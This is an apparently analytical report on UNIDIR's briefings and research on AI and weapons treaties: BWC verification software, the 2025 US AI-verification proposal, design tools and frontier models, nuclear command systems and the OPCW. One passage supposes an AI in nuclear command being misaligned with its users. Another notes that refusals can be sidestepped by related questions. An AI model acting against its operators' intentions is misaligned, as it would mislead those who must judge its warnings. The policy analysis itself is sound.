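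VERIBIO, a project of the University of Hamburg and the Technical University of Hamburg, comes closest to verification in the usual sense. Its researchers are at an early stage of work on monitoring industrial production without exposing a company's confidential methods. If a factory declared that it used a harmless bacterium to make an enzyme, the software would learn the bacterium's normal "fingerprint" and raise an alert when a production run strayed too far from it, because the operators might have substituted a strain that makes something harmful. The alert wouldn't show what they had substituted or why, so someone would have to take a sample or question the company to find out.

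A factory that complies with the ban could set off the alert if it changes its supplier of nutrients, a sensor drifts, or the bacteria mutate. A factory that violates the ban might avoid setting it off by using a strain that behaves almost exactly like the declared one, feeding the system old data, or doing the illegal work in another building.

False alarms would be a serious problem even for an accurate system, because violations are presumably so rare. UNIDIR's account gives no error rates, so this example uses invented ones. If software monitored 10,000 runs a year, one of them illegal, and it caught 90 per cent of illegal runs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of legal ones, it would produce about 100 false alarms a year and probably one real one. Following up each alarm with a visit would require more than 40 per cent of the number of inspections the OPCW used to make at industrial sites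 each year. Setting the software to flag fewer runs would reduce the false alarms but let more violations through.

### Objections to verification

Companies have good reason to worry about inspectors, because a sample or a set of process data might reveal a production strain and the conditions in which it grows, which can be worth a great deal of money. The chemical industry accepted inspections under the CWC, but Nikita Smidovich, who worked on the UN inspections in Iraq, has attributed this partly to "historical guilt" over its role in chemical weapons. Drug companies feel no such guilt about biological weapons. Systems like VERIBIO's might ease the problem if they could show an inspector only whether a process had changed, but companies would first want proof that nobody could reconstruct their methods from the data.

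A clean result could also mislead, because single-use bioreactors allow a plant to switch quickly from one product to another, and what inspectors see may not reflect what the plant makes two days later. Software that searches states' own declarations for inconsistencies is limited because many states don't submit any. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, report that 53 of the 189 BWC states parties had filed no yearly report since 2020. As of mid-2025, 35 had never filed one.

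Revill accepts that no affordable system could guarantee to find every weapon, but argues that an imperfect one would be a valuable defence. He is right as long as governments treat the system's findings as grounds for asking questions. Having no system is also dangerous. When Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories in 2022, the BWC had no inspectors to send. Most states thought the charge baseless, but an independent finding would have been harder for Russia to dismiss than a denial from the accused.

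The political objection is harder to answer, because states disagree about the form of verification as well as its content. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) describe three camps. China, Iran and Russia want a traditional legally binding treaty. Russia has also revived proposals to judge compliance by lists and quantities, which Littlewood and Lentzos say cannot work for biology. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union reject the idea that a single binding instrument is the only way forward, though the EU and the United States have been open to making some declarations compulsory. A varied third group is willing to consider either approach.

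This division affects the new tools because universities and private organisations built most of those shown in August, and open-source analysis lets outsiders examine a state without its consent. According to Littlewood and Lentzos, China, Iran and Russia want only procedures that states have agreed by consensus. They could therefore support verification in principle but still reject evidence from these tools.

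### The American proposal of 2025

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had rejected the protocol, but its position had begun to shift before Trump's announcement. In November 2024, under President Biden, it and six other countries outlined a possible BWC organisation whose staff would, among other things, make familiarisation visits to the highest-security laboratories.

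Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and did not explain what the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen when it found something. He said he would meet international leaders about the project, according to NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025). The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found little substance in the speech. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the speech for making biological weapons a matter for heads of state. Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) urged BWC members to spend less time on the details and use the political opening.

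Analysts broadly agreed on what AI might contribute. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argued that it could help states collect and compare information but could not create a regime they had not agreed to. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, wanted people to make the final judgement on compliance. Two weeks after the speech, Revill published an article on what AI could and could not do for BWC verification. Smith and colleagues cited it when discussing such proposals, which they called largely untested.

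According to Smith and colleagues, AI verification was still at the stage of exploratory discussion in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) as of March 2026. They think an AI system could search scientific papers, satellite images and states' declarations for anomalies. But these sources are incomplete and easy to misread, and the BWC has no body that could assess the results, hear a state's objections or decide what to do next. Revill, Borrie and Lennane had identified much the same problem in 2022, before the United States proposed using AI for verification.

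American doubts about legally binding measures make the problem harder. If states had no duty to declare facilities or admit inspectors, an AI system would have to rely on public information and whatever governments chose to provide, and a state with something to hide would provide very little. The working group on verification proposed in the draft report would at least give states a place to test such a system before deciding whether to trust it.

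## Briefing diplomats on AI and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Revill has made few public statements on AI, and the fullest is available only as a machine-generated summary. On 14 November 2023, the InterAcademy Partnership brought together more than 75 experts from 40 countries for two online sessions to try out the hybrid design for a BWC scientific body, with AI as the test question. Its agenda, *Virtual Meeting on a Scientific Advisory Body* (2023), lists Revill as rapporteur for the morning session, so his main job was to summarise what others said.

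Digital Watch, a website on digital policy, published the summary, which software had written from a recording. According to the summary, Revill said that AI could help create new weapons or widen access to biological ones, that biological data are often hard to reproduce or verify, and that the BWC can adapt to new science. But the software wrongly labelled the meeting as part of a UN trade conference and gave the InterAcademy Partnership's name as the International Academy of Pathology. Outsiders can't check its account of Revill's remarks, because the moderator told participants that the organisers would not release the recording. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention* confirms that the sessions also followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not say who said it.

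Earlier speakers had made many of the points attributed to Revill. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, had explained that AI finds correlations but can give a false sense of cause and effect. Kavita Berger of the US National Academies had said that biological data are often biased or irreproducible, and that turning a computer's design into a physical agent takes other skills. Revill was probably reporting these points, though he may also have agreed with them.

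Some of the other remarks look like his own. He also seems to have joined the general discussion, since the agenda gave him ten minutes but Digital Watch counts nearly 14 minutes of speech, and another participant responded to his comment about how European science advisers frame their questions. He said that states should write their own confidence-building reports and not leave them to chatbots, and that talk of access to technology made him nervous because it was politically sensitive.

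Both warnings are sensible. A confidence-building report is useful partly because officials have to ask their country's laboratories about their work, and a chatbot could produce a fluent report without anyone consulting them. Access is sensitive because states promised cooperation under Article X, and a rule that keeps a powerful AI tool from terrorists could also deny it to a public laboratory in a poorer country.

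Revill's other known statements on AI, from 2020 and October 2025, concern its use in verification. The 2023 summary is the main evidence of his views on whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build, but it is too unreliable to support firm conclusions.

### Design tools and general-purpose models

A smaller group of experts met in Trieste in February 2024 for the second half of the exercise. Their report, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), cites UNIDIR's 2021 study and a BWC working paper when it introduces the hybrid design. The participants thought two kinds of AI were highly relevant to the BWC: biological design tools and large language models (the general-purpose systems behind chatbots).

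A design tool is trained on biological data, such as the sequences and structures of known proteins. A chemist who wants an enzyme that works at high temperatures can enter that requirement, and the tool proposes a chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. She then orders DNA that encodes the chain, puts it into cells, and tests the protein they make. The Trieste participants worried most about this kind of work because someone could also use it to design a toxin.

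A general-purpose language model can explain a scientific paper, suggest an experiment or help work out why one failed. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel describes the concern that such models could give more people the information to work with dangerous pathogens. Design tools mainly extend what a trained biologist can make, which seems more relevant to a state's weapons programme. Language models may increase the number of people who can make anything at all, which seems more relevant to a small group without much training, though a state or a small group could use both kinds of tool.

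The two kinds of tool also call for different controls. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can refuse requests and watch for suspicious users. It can't do this once someone has downloaded the model, and many design tools are small enough to download. One participant in the 2023 meeting said that an ordinary laptop could search for toxin sequences, including ones unlike any already known. DNA providers that screen orders by comparing them with known threats could miss such sequences. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, therefore makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models and biological AI tools.

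The BWC's ban applies in either case, but states need different laws for each kind of tool to meet their duty under Article IV. A law written for chatbot companies might not cover a free protein-design program, and a licensing rule for design tools might not cover a chatbot that helps a novice.

The Trieste report also points out that AI produces only digital outputs. Making a weapon still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people, which remains the best reason to doubt the more alarming claims, although some of the steps are getting easier. NTI reported in its spring 2026 survey of AI and biology that AI coding agents had improved in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology. With such an agent, someone who can't program may be able to run a specialist design tool, which makes the division between the two kinds of AI less clear. The agent still can't do the laboratory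 work, although Vogel notes concern that automated laboratories might one day do some of it for remote customers.

### The briefs for BWC delegates

UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit began a series of online technical briefs while the Working Group was still negotiating the scientific mechanism. UNIDIR says the briefs are meant to turn complicated technical trends into options that diplomats can use, which is in effect a little of what a scientific body would do if the BWC had one. They are also meant to help the Friends of the Chair on science and technology, the diplomats who lead that part of the negotiation.

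The briefing on design tools, held on 26 November 2025, was about how the Biological Weapons Convention should deal with tools that have both peaceful and hostile uses (UNIDIR, *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges*, 2025). The speakers were Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank; Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe; Geoffrey Otim, who founded SynBio Africa; and Yensi Flores Bueso, a researcher at University College Cork. They discussed what the tools could do, their risks and the policies that governments were developing, and they made recommendations and took questions.

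On 5 February 2026, a second panel discussed frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), the panel looked for practical steps to reduce the risks while protecting peaceful biology and cooperation under Article X. The four speakers were Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models; Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation; and Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge.

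Clarissa Rios Rojas, an official from the Implementation Support Unit, moderated both sessions. Neither panel included anyone from UNIDIR, so the recommendations came from the speakers, not from Revill or his programme. UNIDIR helped choose the question and bring the experts to the diplomats. The choice of speakers can influence a negotiation because it affects which risks and remedies delegates hear about.

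The panels included people from Europe, Africa and China, but neither had a speaker from an AI company. This was a gap because developers test their models for dangerous biological knowledge before release and often know more about the results than they publish. Company scientists would have an interest in making their own products sound safe or rivals' products sound dangerous, but independent experts on the same panel could have questioned them in front of delegates.

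UNIDIR's event pages link to recordings but do not summarise what the speakers argued, so a diplomat preparing a statement has to search a 90-minute session for the relevant few minutes. Written notes would have helped, especially for delegations whose officials cover several treaties or could not attend live. UNIDIR did publish an account of the August 2026 dialogues, at which speakers recommended short written briefs. The December 2025 briefing on cyberbiosecurity was also linked to a written text. According to UNIDIR's *Cyberbiosecurity* (2025), the session was to open with the findings of a new UNIDIR paper, and the UNIDIR speaker was Andraz Kastelic of the Security and Technology Programme.

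Delegates also need to consider more than human disease, as UNIDIR's article of 25 November 2026 on the range of biological threats pointed out. A crop disease or a microbe that spoils fuel can be a biological weapon too. The page carries Khotcholava's name, but UNIDIR's *Mariam Khotcholava* describes her as a digital communications specialist, so she may have posted the article rather than written it. The article is right about the treaty's scope, and future briefs on AI could usefully take the same broad view, because a language model that refuses to discuss a human virus may still answer questions about a wheat disease.

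### Watchtower and nuclear weapons

The February brief on frontier AI was part of Watchtower, UNIDIR's EU-funded exercise in horizon scanning, which means looking for developments early enough for governments to respond.

UNIDIR's programmes divide the project sensibly. Security and Technology follows the technology, while the WMD Programme knows what the treaties require and what their members might accept. Revill's appearance at a Watchtower event, in August 2026, was at a session on tools for the BWC. The WMD Programme should therefore get some credit for the project, but not for all of its work on AI.

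Watchtower also held a nuclear briefing on 10 February 2026, before that year's NPT review conference. Yasmin Afina of the Security and Technology Programme opened the session. The panellists were Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Alice Saltini of the Rhode Island School of Design and Shota Kamishima of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Switzerland sponsored the wider series of events. UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026) is about what AI could mean for the NPT's three parts: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

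AI in nuclear command systems is the most dangerous of these subjects and fits the NPT least well. These systems collect warnings of an attack, help leaders decide what to do and carry their orders to the forces. Saltini had already written about this use of AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, a collection by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025). She thought AI could improve intelligence and give commanders a better picture of events, but could also be unreliable, vulnerable to cyberattack or misaligned with its users' intentions. She called for international dialogue and regulation.

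An AI system that combines satellite and radar data could wrongly report incoming missiles. Engineers have to train such a system partly on simulations because there have been no nuclear missile attacks to learn from. A human may still have to approve any launch, but would have only minutes to decide and might have no independent way to check the report. Keeping a human in charge is necessary, but it isn't enough if everything that person sees comes through the same faulty system.

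The NPT does not regulate how the five nuclear-armed states it recognises run their command systems. At a review conference, other members can ask them to promise that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, or to explain how they test AI. Diplomats have to understand where those command systems use AI before they can ask for anything useful. A promise of human control would be hard to verify, and the treaty does not bind the nuclear-armed states outside it.

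Nuclear inspectors already use AI. In October 2024, C4ISRNET reported that the amount of nuclear material under the International Atomic Energy Agency's supervision had grown by a quarter in ten years. The agency uses machine learning to flag events in surveillance video, such as the unexpected removal of a cask of radioactive material, and a human then reviews the footage. It has also trained AI models to search news, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Using AI this way is much easier than using it to detect biological weapons, as some have proposed, because the agency already has cameras in place, declarations to check the footage against, and the right to send inspectors.

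The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests uses machine learning to sort signals from its network of 306 stations. It planned to offer the software to member states, which could then do more of their own analysis.

Peaceful uses attract less attention, but they could cause a familiar argument about access. NPT members have promised to cooperate on civilian nuclear technology. If AI becomes important for designing or running reactors, states that can't get the best tools may argue that this promise covers them too. BWC states could make much the same argument about biological design tools under Article X.

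### Chemical weapons

Members of the CWC can turn to the OPCW, which has its own scientists. C4ISRNET reported that the OPCW set up a temporary working group on AI to start work in 2025 and run for two years. The group was to assess how AI affects the risk of chemical weapons and how the OPCW might use AI. Hong Li, an OPCW official, said that language models could make it easier for terrorists or hostile governments to find instructions for chemical weapons. He also worried about cheap agricultural drones, which already carry tanks and sprayers.

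Jonathan Forman's 2020 essay for UNIDIR was mainly about how AI could help inspectors, whereas the OPCW group also had to consider how AI could help an attacker. Forman later served as science adviser in the Trieste exercise.

A two-year group can call in specialists, test claims and settle disagreements, which is hard to do in a webinar. UNIDIR therefore has more reason to fill the gap in the BWC than to duplicate this work for chemical weapons. The Trieste participants wanted a similar temporary working group for biology, in which virologists, biochemists and AI specialists would study protein design together.

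Toxins, the poisons that living things make, are one subject on which the WMD Programme could usefully brief diplomats. Both the BWC and the CWC cover them, so a protein-design tool that produced a new toxin would concern both treaties, whose diplomats mostly work in different cities. Revill's programme covers both treaties, so it would be well suited to write a joint brief for Geneva and The Hague.

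### Can briefings keep up?

Diplomats hear very different accounts of AI and biological weapons. One participant in the November 2023 meeting thought the risk was low at that stage and most of the feared harms were imaginary, but wanted precautions because AI was developing quickly. In December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, the UN Secretary-General told BWC negotiators that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe from which the world never recovers. A good brief would help delegates judge such statements by explaining who was using which AI model and for what purpose.

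The best experimental evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is a strong reason to doubt that a chatbot could simply turn an untrained person into a competent laboratory worker in 2025, because the trial measured people's laboratory work rather than models' answers to questions.

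The trial does not rule out that the models helped. If, hypothetically, 5 per cent of novices could finish the work unaided and 10 per cent could do so with AI, an evenly split trial of this size would have about four successes in one group and eight in the other. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, so the trial could fail to detect a real doubling of the success rate. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, or about the much stronger models that companies have released since.

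Developers' newer assessments are more worrying. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as reaching its lower risk threshold, for help with existing chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

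These assessments concern later models and a different question, so they don't contradict the trial. A company may treat a threshold as reached because it can't rule out the danger, even if it hasn't seen anyone make a weapon. A delegate would probably be too relaxed about current models after hearing only about the trial, and might think the laboratory work no longer mattered after hearing only about the company's threshold.

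UNIDIR can organise a webinar much faster than the OPCW can complete a two-year study, which gives its briefs an advantage here. But delegates can't learn from a February 2026 recording what a model released that November can do. Written work also becomes outdated. The collection that includes Saltini's chapter grew out of briefs for EU officials, and its introduction to AI gives ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 as current examples. The Trieste report said that AI could not reason towards new research questions and hypotheses. It warned that this might change, and by late 2026 the limit no longer applied to the best models.

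The Trieste participants suggested two remedies: a plain-language primer on AI for states parties and a continuing review of the technology. UNIDIR could adopt both without waiting for a new BWC body. It could update the primer before each BWC meeting and date every claim about what AI can do. The primer would cost little compared with the proposed scientific mechanism, and NTI already publishes regular surveys that could supply some of the material. Getting reliable information from companies would be harder, because they may have commercial and security reasons for withholding test results.

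Better briefings would not settle what governments should do. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI for biological weapons are disconnected from reality. The BWC's difficulties with verification partly support his scepticism. But states can regulate DNA orders, require companies to test their models and decide who may use the most dangerous design tools without a new agreement. The BWC already obliges them to prevent biological weapons at home, and briefings can help the officials who have to write the necessary laws.
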